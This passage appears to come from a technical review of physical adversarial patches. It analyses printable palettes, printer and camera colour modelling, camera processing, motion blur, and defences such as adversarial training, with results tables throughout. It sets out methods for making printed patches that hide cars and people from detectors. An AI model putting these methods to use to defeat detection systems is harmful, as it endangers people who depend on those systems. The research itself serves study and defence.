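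This could be due to chance or to the patches' different origins. Bagley and colleagues took the standard patch from Thys and colleagues and generated the version without NPS themselves. If they used the published patch rather than recomputing it, the comparison also reflects any other differences between the two optimisation runs.

The penalty could also help the optimiser by keeping colours away from the extremes. Attackers usually brighten and darken the patch at random during optimisation and cut off any value above 1. If a texel is at 0.95 and brightening adds 0.1, the result is cut to 1, and a small change in the texel no longer affects the score. A texel at 0.7 would still provide a useful gradient. Repeating the test with a list of arbitrary mid-range colours would show whether printability contributes to the benefit.

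### Two patches that differ only in their colours

Shrestha and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of printable colours. They optimised two patches for vehicle roofs, each 2.0 metres wide, with the same 17 recorded settings. One patch could use colours from a colour cube, an evenly spaced grid of red, green and blue values. The other could use only a palette of eight colours, reduced from those measured on the printed chart. Both patches also had to follow the same cargo-marking design, the most restrictive level in their earlier comparison.

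Instead of relying on a penalty alone, they moved every colour in the patch to one on its list. They also guided the optimiser with a "soft minimum" of the distances to the listed colours:

$$-\beta \log \sum_{k} e^{-\Delta E_k/\beta}, \qquad \beta = 0.25$$

$\Delta E_k$ is the difference between the current colour and the *k*th colour on the list. With the soft minimum, colours at distances of 5.0 and 5.1 have about 60 and 40 per cent of the influence on the gradient, so the optimiser can still move towards either. A colour at a distance of 7 would have almost no influence. An ordinary minimum would let only the nearest listed colour affect the gradient.

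The restriction worked as intended. The median ΔE between each patch's colours and the nearest printable colour was 8.0 for the colour-cube patch and 0.0 for the measured-palette patch.

They repeated each optimisation with three random seeds and tested the patches digitally on eleven models. They tested one model, CLIPSeg, with three text prompts, making thirteen conditions. With one of these prompts, CLIPSeg found no vehicles in the clean images, so the attack success rate (ASR) is undefined for that condition. The table gives the mean ASR for the other twelve and for the size-matched control, the unoptimised cargo design.

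| Model | Control | Colour cube | Measured palette | Difference | Do the three-run ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Segmentation* | | | | | |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | No |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | No |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | No |
| FCN-R50 | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | Yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | Yes |
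| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003 | Yes |
| *Segmentation from a text prompt* | | | | | |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.326 | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.370 | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122 | No |
| *Detection* | | | | | |
| YOLOv8n | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018 | No |
| FCOS | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010 | No |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007 | Barely separate |
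| RetinaNet | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002 | Yes |

The printable palette made the patch stronger against three of the six ordinary segmentation models, although the gain on SegFormer-B2 was tiny. It made the patch weaker against CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. Subtracting the control makes the loss on CLIPSeg look larger. With the prompt "a parked car", net attack success fell by almost three quarters, from 0.166 to 0.044. On the detectors, neither patch did much better than the control.

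DeepLabv3 found only 27 per cent of the vehicles in the clean images, so the large gain on that model applies to a minority of them. The palettes differed most on DeepLabv3 and CLIPSeg, neither of which was used to compute the patches. The choice of colours therefore seems to affect how well a patch transfers to other models, as well as its strength against the models used to design it.

In the first run, the printable palette did better on all six ordinary segmentation models, but three of those results became uncertain when Shrestha and colleagues added two more runs. Three runs are still few, because even if the palettes were equally good, their ranges would separate completely one time in ten. The ranges separated clearly in seven of twelve comparisons, which is more than chance would normally produce, but all seven come from the same six patches, so they are not independent confirmations.

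The colour cube and the measured colours are both fixed lists, and many of the measured colours fall between the cube's entries. Neither palette contains the other, so the rule that a restriction can't improve the best possible patch on screen doesn't apply here.

The test also compared the patches as digital composites, so the colour-cube patch kept colours that the printer would have changed, and the main benefit of printable colours was left out. Printing both patches might have favoured the measured palette more, but the group's small trial with printed decals used only the patch with measured colours.

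### Does saturation, number of colours or hue explain the result?

The measured palette was duller than the colour cube and had fewer colours. Either difference might have helped by steering the optimiser towards simpler patterns. To check, Shrestha and colleagues optimised eleven more patches with the same settings and tested them all on SegFormer-B0. One used the measured palette again, and the others used versions of it with different chroma, hues or numbers of colours.

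| Palette | Number of colours | Mean chroma | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 8 | 32.8 | 0.151 |
| Measured, chroma halved | 8 | 16.4 | 0.103 |
| Measured, chroma raised by half | 8 | 47.7 | 0.146 |
| Measured, chroma doubled | 8 | 58.6 | 0.142 |
| Fewer measured colours | 3 | 31.9 | 0.110 |
| Fewer measured colours | 5 | 31.7 | 0.119 |
| More measured colours | 16 | 34.0 | 0.107 |
| More measured colours | 32 | 33.7 | 0.126 |
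| Random hues, A | 8 | 30.2 | 0.035 |
| Random hues, B | 8 | 32.8 | 0.113 |
| Random hues, C | 8 | 27.5 | 0.136 |

A palette more vivid than the measured one, with a mean chroma of 58.6 compared with 54.6 for the colour cube, worked about as well as the measured palette. Only the palette with half the chroma was clearly weaker. Patch strength showed no trend as the number of colours varied between 3 and 32.

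The three random-hue palettes kept the number of colours and each colour's intended lightness and chroma, but gave each colour a new hue at random. Their success rates ranged from 0.035 to 0.136, with a standard deviation of about 0.053, three times the variation between repeated runs of one palette. Some of the new colours lost chroma because they fell outside what a screen can show, but this can't explain the spread, because the palette with the lowest chroma had the highest success rate.

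The specific colours a printer can make therefore seem to matter more than their number or vividness, so it is risky to generalise from one printer. Against SegFormer-B0, the colour cube's mean success rate of 0.106 is close to that of several other palettes in the table, while the measured palette had the highest rate of all. The measured palette may have been a lucky set of colours. If so, another printer's palette could easily do worse than the cube.

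Shrestha and colleagues do not establish the cause. The cargo design may be partly responsible, because they penalised colours that differed too much from it. A palette with hues far from the design would then leave the optimiser fewer useful choices. Repeating the test without the design would show whether the model itself is sensitive to particular hues.

The follow-up also optimised each palette only once, so differences below about 0.04 could be chance. The clearest effects are the weak result for palette A and, less securely, the result for halved chroma. The follow-up used only one model, and in the main experiment a palette could help against one model and hurt against another.

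### Learning what the printer and camera do

Restricting the palette guarantees that every colour is printable, but the printed colour may still differ from the one requested. For example, dull red might print even duller, while bright red prints as the intended dull red. Sharif and colleagues dealt with this by recording the colour their printer produced for each request, then choosing the request whose result was closest to the design.

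An attacker can build this correction into the optimisation by training a small neural network to predict how each colour will look once printed and photographed. The network learns from pairs of colours, one from a digital chart and the other from a photograph of the printed chart. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) describes such a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on a chart photographed from 50 centimetres. The network's prediction of a printed sticker was closer to the real photograph than the original design was.

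*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used an even smaller network, with only 387 adjustable numbers. It takes a colour's red, green and blue values, passes them through two hidden layers of 16 units and returns three new values. During optimisation, the network converts the patch's colours before the program places the patch in the scene, so the target model receives an approximation of the photographed print.

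The network supplies a gradient, which a real printer does not. Suppose every red value from 0.8 to 1.0 comes out at about 0.7. The network's output is then almost flat over that range, so making the red brighter barely improves the optimiser's objective. The optimiser can instead search for a change that would still show after printing, without a separate penalty for unprintable colours.

The network handles each colour separately, so it can't reproduce ink spreading across a border or a highlight on one part of the patch. It also learns only one combination of printer, material, camera and light, and may be wrong when the camera adjusts its white balance. Huang and colleagues showed that calibrated images looked more like photographs of the real patch, but they didn't report success rates with and without calibration, so its effect on the attack is unknown.

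A simpler option is to make the patch tolerate colour errors without predicting them. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) uses gamma correction, which raises each colour value to a power, and optimises the patch against whichever power in a set range weakens it most. With a power of 1.2, for example, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.44. But 0 and 1 stay the same whatever the power, so gamma correction can't simulate the lighter black of matte paper or a pure red that prints as dull red.

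If an attacker has the printer, measured colours or a learned mapping should be more reliable than a penalty based on someone else's list of printable colours. Most of the evidence for this concerns colour accuracy. To show that these methods also make attacks stronger, researchers would need to print patches made with each method and test them with the same camera and controls.

### Screens in place of print

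A patch shown on a screen needs no ink. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to a car and filmed the car with a phone from 4 metres away. They left out the non-printability score (NPS) because they had no printer to account for, and Bagley and colleagues later did the same.

The wider range of colours did not guarantee success. Hoory and colleagues filmed the car from the left with one fixed set of patterns. The detector, YOLOv2, gives one score for the presence of an object and another for the class "car". It missed the car in 90 per cent of frames with patterns that lowered the product of the two scores, in 9.5 per cent with patterns that lowered only the class score, and in none with patterns that lowered only the object score. These rates count every frame in which YOLOv2 failed to report a car,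 including any it would have missed with blank screens.

Screens also reflect sunlight and their surroundings. Hoory and colleagues varied the brightness and contrast of the patterns during optimisation to prepare for this, but they tested in an underground car park, away from direct sun. Outdoors, reflections could severely reduce a screen's contrast. If its white is 250 times as bright as its black, and reflected daylight adds 100 times the black's brightness to both, the contrast falls from 250:1 to about 3.5:1. A matte print keeps its contrast better because stronger daylight brightens its light and dark areas in proportion.

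## Why does a patch work on one camera and fail on another?

Two cameras produce different images of the same print in the same light because their lenses and sensors differ and each manufacturer tunes the image signal processor (ISP) differently. Detectors usually still find ordinary people and cars despite these differences. But an attacker computes a patch's exact colours and shapes, and may not have allowed for how a particular camera changes them.

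### From light to a finished image

The sensor behind the lens measures brightness but not colour. To record colour, manufacturers cover its elements with a mosaic of filters, usually half green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, describe the raw value that each element records. In slightly simplified form, it is

$$I = b + \kappa \min(e_s,\ e + n) + n_q$$

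Here *e* is the number of electrons the light releases, *n* is the number that appear without light, and $e_s$ is the most the element can hold. The gain κ amplifies the result, *b* is the value recorded in darkness, and $n_q$ is the error from converting the signal to a whole number.

Too much light can erase part of a patch's pattern from the image. Suppose each sensor element can hold at most 10,000 electrons, and the exposure releases 12,000 where the patch is white and 10,500 where it is pale yellow. Both areas record 10,000, so the border between them disappears.

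Too little light makes the image noisy. *ISPCloak* (2026) distinguishes shot noise, which depends on the amount of light, from read noise, which doesn't. Shot noise grows with the square root of the signal. A reading of 10,000 electrons typically varies by about 100, or 1 per cent, while a reading of 100 varies by about 10, or 10 per cent.

The ISP then turns the raw values into a picture, but the order of the steps varies from one ISP to another. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, attacked two commercial ISPs, the ARM Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2. The Mali reduces noise before it fills in the missing colours, while the Myriad reduces it both before and after.

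| Stage | Effect on the patch's edges | Effect on its colours |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Blurs them, often more near the corners of the frame | Can leave coloured fringes |
| Colour filter array | Samples each colour at only some of the pixels | Leaves two of the three colour values missing at every pixel |
| Noise | Makes them ragged, especially in dim light | Adds random speckle |
| Demosaicing | Softens them and can add false colours | Fills in the missing values from neighbouring pixels |
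| Denoising | Removes faint edges and keeps bold ones | Evens out small variations |
| White balance | Little effect | Scales red, green and blue separately, which shifts every colour |
| Tone mapping | Strengthens them in dark areas and weakens them in bright ones | Changes brightness and often vividness |
| Sharpening | Exaggerates them and can add halos | Little effect inside a plain block |
| Compression | Blurs borders between colours of similar brightness | Averages colour over small groups of pixels |

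Demosaicing can add colour to a patch that has none. The simplest ISP that Phan and colleagues used fills in each missing colour value with the average of the nearest readings of that colour. If a vertical border between black (0) and white (1) falls just before a red-filtered element, the last black pixel in that row comes out dark red, with red, green and blue values of (0.5, 0, 0), and the first white one comes out pale orange (1, 0.75, 0.5). Commercial ISPs use more careful methods, which leave fainter colour fringes.

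A second simple ISP added a bilateral filter to reduce noise. This filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, but gives little weight to a neighbour of a very different colour. With Phan and colleagues' settings, a neighbour whose colour differs by 0.05 gets 94 per cent of the weight of an identical one, and a neighbour that differs by 0.5 gets about 0.1 per cent. The filter therefore smooths away faint texture but keeps bold borders, so denoising should harm a faint perturbation more than a patch made of contrasting blocks.

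Tone mapping changes contrast unevenly. A common curve raises each value to the power 1/2.2. Raw values of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.35 and 0.48, so the gap between them widens, while 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.90 and 0.95, so that gap halves. White balance depends on the camera's estimate of the lighting, which it may base on the scene. If two cameras estimate the lighting differently, the same print will have different colours in their images.

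### Attacks fitted to one camera

Phan and colleagues showed that these differences can decide whether an attack works. They tested faint perturbations of whole images, added to raw data or displayed on a monitor, but no printed patches.

Commercial ISPs are closed and provide no gradients, so Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each one and used the network's gradients instead. Their first version produced convincing images, but its gradients often steered the attack in the wrong direction, because two functions can have nearly the same values and still have different gradients. They improved it by perturbing the images they wanted to attack, running those through the real ISP and training the network further on the results. This raised the attack's success rate by more than 12 percentage points at every perturbation size they tried.

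For the main test, they displayed 1,000 photographs on a monitor and captured them with one camera. They then altered the raw data by up to about 3 per cent of its full range and passed it through four ISPs to the same type of classifier. The table gives the results when they ignored what happened on the other ISPs.

| Attack computed for | Myriad 2 | Mali-C71 | Bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
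|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

An attack on the targeted image signal processor (ISP) counted as a success only if it produced the attacker's chosen label, while any wrong label counted on the other ISPs. The real gap is therefore wider than the table shows.

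The two simple ISPs differ only in the bilateral filter. An attack computed with the filter worked 94.3 per cent of the time when the filter was removed, but one computed without it worked only 40.4 per cent of the time when the filter was added. An attack designed for a camera that is harder to attack may therefore also work on an easier one.

Phan and colleagues next tried to fool one ISP and leave the rest unaffected. They minimised

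$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)$$

where *f* is the camera and classifier under attack, *t* is the chosen label, and each $f_i$ is the same classifier behind another ISP. The first term rewards the wrong label. The others penalise any change in what the classifier reports through the remaining ISPs. Success on the chosen ISP was between 92.2 and 98.2 per cent, and no other ISP led to a wrong label more than 4.8 per cent of the time. A company that tested its classifier with one camera could therefore miss an attack that works on another.

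The lens can make a similar difference. In a separate test, Phan and colleagues displayed perturbed images on the monitor and photographed them through two lenses, using the same ISP for both. Attacks succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with the lens they were made for and less than 10 per cent with the other. The perturbations made for each lens differed in the size of their details, presumably because each lens preserves some sizes better than others.

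An attack that ignored the camera succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with up to 95 per cent for an attack of the same strength that modelled it. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of modelling the camera over normal practice, since physical attackers usually optimise over random changes such as blur and brightness. The camera also stood on a tripod directly facing the monitor, so the attack didn't have to work at different distances or angles.

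### One patch for six cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the opposite aim of making a printed patch that works on any camera. They also trained a neural network to imitate an ISP, using 2,270 pairs of images from an open-source simulator. Their network takes six extra numbers that control colour, tone and denoising, so it can imitate many ISPs instead of one.

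They then set up a game between the patch and the settings. For 20 steps, the program improves the patch while the ISP settings stay fixed. For the next 20, it keeps the patch fixed and looks for settings that help the detector find the person. In the notation used earlier, the goal is

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\ \max_{\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\left[\,S\big(A(f_{\mathrm{ISP}}(p,\Theta),\,x,\,t)\big)\,\right]$$

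where Θ stands for the six settings and $f_{\mathrm{ISP}}$ for the imitation ISP.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) would average over the settings instead of looking for the worst ones. Suppose one patch gives detector scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 on three cameras, and another gives 0.35 on all three. The first has the lower average, but with a threshold of 0.5 the detector still finds the person on the third camera. The game favours the second patch because its worst score is lower.

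A real ISP processes the patch and its surroundings together, so its white balance, for example, can depend on both. The simulation leaves out the effect of the surroundings because, during optimisation, the imitation ISP processes the patch alone and the program then pastes the result into an ordinary photograph.

For the physical test, one person carried each printed patch while another stood nearby without one. Wei and colleagues took 20 photographs per patch with each of two cameras and four phones, then ran the photographs through YOLOv5, the detector they had used to compute the patch. The table includes two reduced versions of their method, one without any ISP and one with random ISP settings instead of the game.

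| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard patch (Thys and colleagues) | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| New method, no ISP | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| New method, random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
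| New method, full | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

The random-noise patch never hid the person, so coverage doesn't explain the results. The full method succeeded in 115 of 120 photographs, compared with 84 and 82 for the two reduced versions.

The improvement came from searching for the ISP settings that hurt the patch most. Simulating the ISP with random settings didn't help, since the patch made without any ISP did just as well. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that stronger random changes of colour and noise made their patches worse at long range.

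Modelling the camera also can't explain most of the gap between the standard patch and the new one, because the version without any ISP already raised the average from 17.5 to 70 per cent. The standard patch was weak against this detector even in digital tests, where it hid only 19.7 per cent of people.

The test is weaker evidence that the standard patch behaves differently on different cameras. With 20 photographs per camera, a single photograph changes a camera's success rate by 5 percentage points. The rates ranged from 0 to 35 per cent, but differences that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the true rate were 17.5 per cent on all six cameras. The five photographs from each session were probably similar to one another, which makes chance differences even more likely. The differences between cameras for the two reduced versions are also no larger than chance would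 produce.

### Does camera processing weaken a patch?

In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, simulated image signal processing (ISP) mostly strengthened the attacks, although they describe the ISP as a natural defender that inherently weakens them. They ran images of 855 people through four simulated ISP settings and compared the results with the original images.

| Patch | Original | ISP 1 | ISP 2 | ISP 3 | ISP 4 |
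|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% | 14.9% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Standard patch | 19.7% | 38.3% | 30.4% | 28.2% | 22.9% |
| AdvCloak | 12.6% | 30.4% | 23.7% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| T-SEA | 44.5% | 53.0% | 52.7% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| New method, full | 54.4% | 64.5% | 73.8% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

They tested nine patches, including random noise, which makes 36 comparisons with the original images. The attack success rate (ASR) rose in 35 of them and fell in one, from 14.6 to 14.1 per cent for a T-shirt patch.

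Part of the increase seems to come from the processing itself making people harder to detect, since ASR doubled even for random noise under the first setting. But the eight optimised patches' net success, meaning their ASR minus the random-noise rate, still rose in 28 of 32 comparisons. The standard patch's net success, for example, went from 12.4 to 23.4 percentage points under the first setting.

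Some settings may still weaken a patch. The game finds such settings and produces a stronger patch as a result. Four settings are also a small sample of what cameras do. But an ordinary ISP can strengthen a patch as well as weaken it, so a user can't rely on the camera for protection.

### Noise, exposure and movement

Noise can also help a patch. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, pasted existing patches into 5,000 photographs, then added one of three kinds of artificial noise to the whole image. The table shows the accuracy for four of the ten classifiers they tested.

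| Classifier | Clean | Patch only | Patch and Gaussian noise | Patch and shot noise | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 64.9% | 62.8% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 66.1% |

The comparison has no column for noise without a patch. Noise alone lowers accuracy, so the table can't show how much of the extra damage comes from combining noise with a patch. The tests on five detectors also omit noise alone. In those tests, YOLOv8's accuracy score fell from 36.7 on clean images to 33.4 with a patch and 15.9 with a patch and noise.

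The patches' success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 7 per cent without noise to between 28 and 30 per cent with it. These rates appear to count only the label that each patch was designed to produce, because the patches had reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 22 points with a success rate of only 7 per cent. Noise alone would rarely produce that label, so the rise suggests that noise made the patches more effective. Noise probably obscures the real object more than the bold patch, which gives the patch more influence on the result.

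Noise from a real camera may interfere less with recognizing the object than Kumar and Agarwal's tests suggest. They added noise to finished photographs, but a camera's image signal processor (ISP) removes much of the sensor's noise before the model receives the image. They also used impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white and is unusual in a working camera.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. On average, 78 per cent of pixels differed from one image to the next, counting any pixel that changed by at least one step out of 255. The square root of the summed squared changes averaged 8,264. In a full-HD colour image, that would be a typical change of only about three steps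 per colour value, which is small beside the contrasts in most patches.

#### Motion blur

In dim light, a camera often keeps its shutter open for longer, and anything that moves meanwhile becomes blurred. If a patch crosses the view at speed *v* during an exposure of length τ, each point on it smears across a distance *v*τ. As a share of the patch's width *W*, the blur is

$$\frac{v\tau}{W}$$

which doesn't depend on the distance to the camera. At 10 metres per second and an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the blur is 10 centimetres, or a third of the width of a 0.3-metre patch. In bright sun, an exposure of a thousandth of a second reduces this to 1 centimetre. The blur merges blocks only along the direction of movement, so horizontal stripes would survive a sideways pass better than vertical ones.

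Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested printed patches under motion blur. They used three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors because they considered it unsafe to drive real cars fast enough in the space they had. They measured the detector's average confidence that a car was present.

| Detector | Real cars, no patch | Real cars, patch | Moving toys, no patch | Moving toys, patch |
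|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without local training | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Trained on images of the site | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

The patches still worked on the moving toys, and against the locally trained detector they lowered confidence even more than on the real cars. These results don't isolate the effect of the blur, because the toys and their patches were also much smaller than the real ones. Testing the same toys at rest would have isolated it.

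Woo and Lee filmed printed roof patches on real cars from about 40 metres up. They divided the detector's average score with the patch by its average score without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. In one set of recordings, the ratio was 0.34 for moving cars, 0.25 for parked cars in sun and 0.26 for parked cars in shade. In another set, the ratios were 0.29, 0.29 and 0.20. Movement therefore weakened the attack only a little, and bright sun did not clearly help or hurt it. However, cameras usually adjust their exposure to the light, so comparing sun with shade doesn't show the effect of a badly chosen exposure.

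Woo and Lee also added random brightening, darkening, rain, snow and fog during optimisation to prepare patches for poor conditions. In ordinary digital images, roof patches prepared this way reduced the detector's score by 54 per cent instead of 73. But the detector's AP also fell, from 6.0 to 4.1, which suggests a stronger attack. The two measures conflicted in the same way for patches placed around the car, so it is unclear whether the preparation helped.

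Cao and colleagues filmed a standing pedestrian from a car approaching at about 7 kilometres per hour. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when they held blank paper, but missed them when they held the printed patch. This barely tested motion blur, because the car covered only about 2 centimetres in a hundredth of a second and was heading towards the patch instead of past it.

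A shaking camera can also blur a patch, but the available figures come from a thermal attack. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports success rates at 20 metres of 48 per cent with a shaking camera and 44 per cent with a moving one when the detector needs a confidence of 0.5 to report a person. With a threshold of 0.3, the rates were 11 and 24 per cent, so the threshold mattered at least as much as the kind of movement.

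### Camera processing as a defence

Zhang and colleagues tried to use camera processing to remove adversarial perturbations. Their defence takes a finished image and estimates the raw data a sensor would have recorded. It then rebuilds the picture twice, once with a neural network and once with a conventional ISP, and blends the results. This process should remove perturbations that don't resemble anything a real sensor records. They trained the networks on 20,000 pairs of raw and finished images from a phone and a professional camera.

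Against a standard attack that changed each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255, the classifier ResNet-101 was right 66.2 per cent of the time with this defence and 21.7 per cent with JPEG compression. Real raw data seemed essential, because accuracy fell to 47.3 per cent when Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on artificial raw data instead.

An attacker who knows about the defence can optimise an attack against it. One technique runs the real defence but computes the gradient from a simpler, differentiable approximation of it. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 38.9 per cent with the camera-based defence, compared with 6.4 per cent or less for the six other defences tested.

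Zhang and colleagues included the conventional ISP partly because it provides no gradient to an attacker, but Phan and colleagues had already overcome that obstacle with their imitation networks. A similar network, trained to imitate the whole defence, might give a stronger attack than the one Zhang and colleagues tried.

There is less reason to expect this defence to stop a printed patch. Zhang and colleagues tested it on faint perturbations that were added to finished images and so had never passed through a camera. A printed patch reaches the model through a real sensor and ISP, so whatever remains of it already looks like something a camera can record.

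#### Defences against the camera-agnostic patch

Wei and colleagues tested three other defences against their full patch: JPEG compression, a program called SAC that looks for patches and removes them, and adversarial training, which retrains the detector on images that contain the patch.

| Defence | AP in digital tests | ASR in photographs of the print |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 95.8% |
| JPEG compression | 36.8 | 93.3% |
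| SAC | 46.0 | 95.8% |
| Adversarial training | 96.3 | 0% |

Compression had almost no effect on the full patch but raised the success rates of the two reduced versions from about 70 to about 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with SHIELD, a JPEG-based defence. It worked well against patches of random pixels, which contain a lot of fine detail, but gave little protection against smooth adversarial ones.

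SAC helped slightly in digital tests but not at all with the printed patch. It learned to recognise patches from examples, and a photograph of a print may look too different from those examples.

Adversarial training stopped the attack, and AP on ordinary images fell only from 85.0 to 84.6. Training on any one of the three versions also protected against the other two, with attack success rates of at most 10.8 per cent. But AP was higher with the patch (96.3) than without it (84.6), so the detector may have learned to treat the patch as a sign that a person is present. If so, the training may not help against a different family of patches. Hu and colleagues partly restored their thermal attack by computing a new patch against the retrained detector, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

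In *ARMOR*, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on images of cars with patches of random pixels, rather than any particular adversarial patch, and blacked out the background in some of the images. With a printed adversarial patch on a real car, the detector's confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary training. In digital tests, a patch computed against the defended detector lowered confidence to 0.62, and the strongest of several further attacks lowered it to 0.48, just below the usual threshold of 0.5. On moving toy cars without a patch, the defended detector's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary training, perhaps because it had learned to depend on details of cars that motion blur removes.

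Shrestha and colleagues point out that tests of defences need a size-matched control as much as tests of attacks do. Without one, a defence can appear to counteract the pattern when it has only helped the detector cope with a covered roof. Wang and colleagues did include random patches in their digital tests. These lowered the *ARMOR* detector's confidence only from 0.92 to 0.87, while the adversarial patch computed without knowledge of the defence lowered it to 0.73. Most of the remaining drop therefore came from the pattern.

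## Does optimising through real prints and photographs help?

Simulated printers and cameras are never exact, so an attacker might do better to print a patch, photograph it and use the photograph to improve the design. The obstacle is that gradient methods need to know how the model's score *S* changes when each texel changes. If *p* is the design and *c* is the captured image, the chain rule splits this into two parts:

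$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial c}\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial p}$$

The model gives the effect of each captured pixel on the score, but neither the printer nor the camera gives the effect of each texel on the captured image.

An attacker could measure the gradient through a real printer and camera by changing one colour value at a time and reprinting the patch. But a patch of 400 by 400 texels has 480,000 colour values, so each optimisation step would take 480,000 prints, and camera noise would hide the effect of most of the changes.

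### Ways around the missing derivative

| Approach | What the attacker needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulated changes | A plausible range for each distortion | Computing time | The real distortion may lie outside the range |
| Learned stand-in | Pairs of designs and photographs from similar hardware | One round of printing, then computing time | The stand-in's images or gradients may be wrong |
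| Real process forward, approximate derivative backward | The hardware, or a realistic simulator, throughout optimisation | A new capture at every step | The approximation may point the wrong way |
| Learning in the physical scene | The target, a camera and a projector or screen, all in place | Many captures at one site | The pattern may suit only that site |

Random simulated changes, as in EOT, require the least knowledge of the hardware. Shrestha and colleagues describe their simulated printing as a narrow form of domain randomisation, which varies a simulation widely in the hope that reality will fall within the range covered. They did not test whether also varying the rendered materials and lighting would bring their simulation closer to real photographs.

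### A learned translation from design to photograph

In 2019, Jan, Messou and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a digital picture looks after it is printed and photographed (*Connecting the Digital and Physical World*). They printed and photographed 200 pictures to train it, and found that more pictures would hardly have improved the imitation.

They then perturbed 102 other pictures, with an ε of 30, to make a classifier return the label it had given the lowest probability. Every attack method succeeded on all the pictures on screen. The table gives the success rates after printing and photographing.

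| Method | Photographs given the chosen label |
|---|---|
| No allowance for printing or viewing conditions | 0% |
| EOT with random size, angle and position | 78% |
| EOT with real photographs of the unaltered print | 55% |
| EOT starting from the network's imitation photograph | 91% |
| EOT starting from a second network's more faithful imitation | 85% |
| EOT starting from a real photograph | 84% |

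Random changes of size, angle and position raised success from 0 to 78 per cent without any information about the printer or camera. A method from Evtimov and colleagues that also used real photographs had a lower success rate. It uses photographs of the unaltered print and adds the perturbation by computer, so the perturbation isn't printed until it has been optimised.

The same is true of Jan and colleagues' method. Their network converts the original picture, and the attack then adds a perturbation to the result. The optimisation therefore doesn't account for how printing will change the perturbation. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' colour network and Phan and colleagues' ISP imitations both process the attacker's pattern during optimisation.

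Realism doesn't seem to explain the improvement from 78 to 91 per cent, because the more faithful imitation and the real photograph did slightly worse than the rougher imitation. Jan and colleagues suggest that the rougher imitation was easier to attack because it had lost features of the original object. The differences among the three are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that greater fidelity helped.

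The new method still outperformed EOT on hardware that the network had not learned from. With a different phone, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for EOT. With a sharper printer, the rates were 97 and 91 per cent, so changing the printer raised EOT's success rate as much as the network had. The network had learned only from front views, but at a viewing angle of 45 degrees the new method succeeded 62 per cent of the time and EOT 33 per cent.

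### Approximating only the derivative

An attacker can use a real printer and camera to produce the image and a simpler function to estimate the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, to attack defences that process an image in ways that provide no useful gradient.

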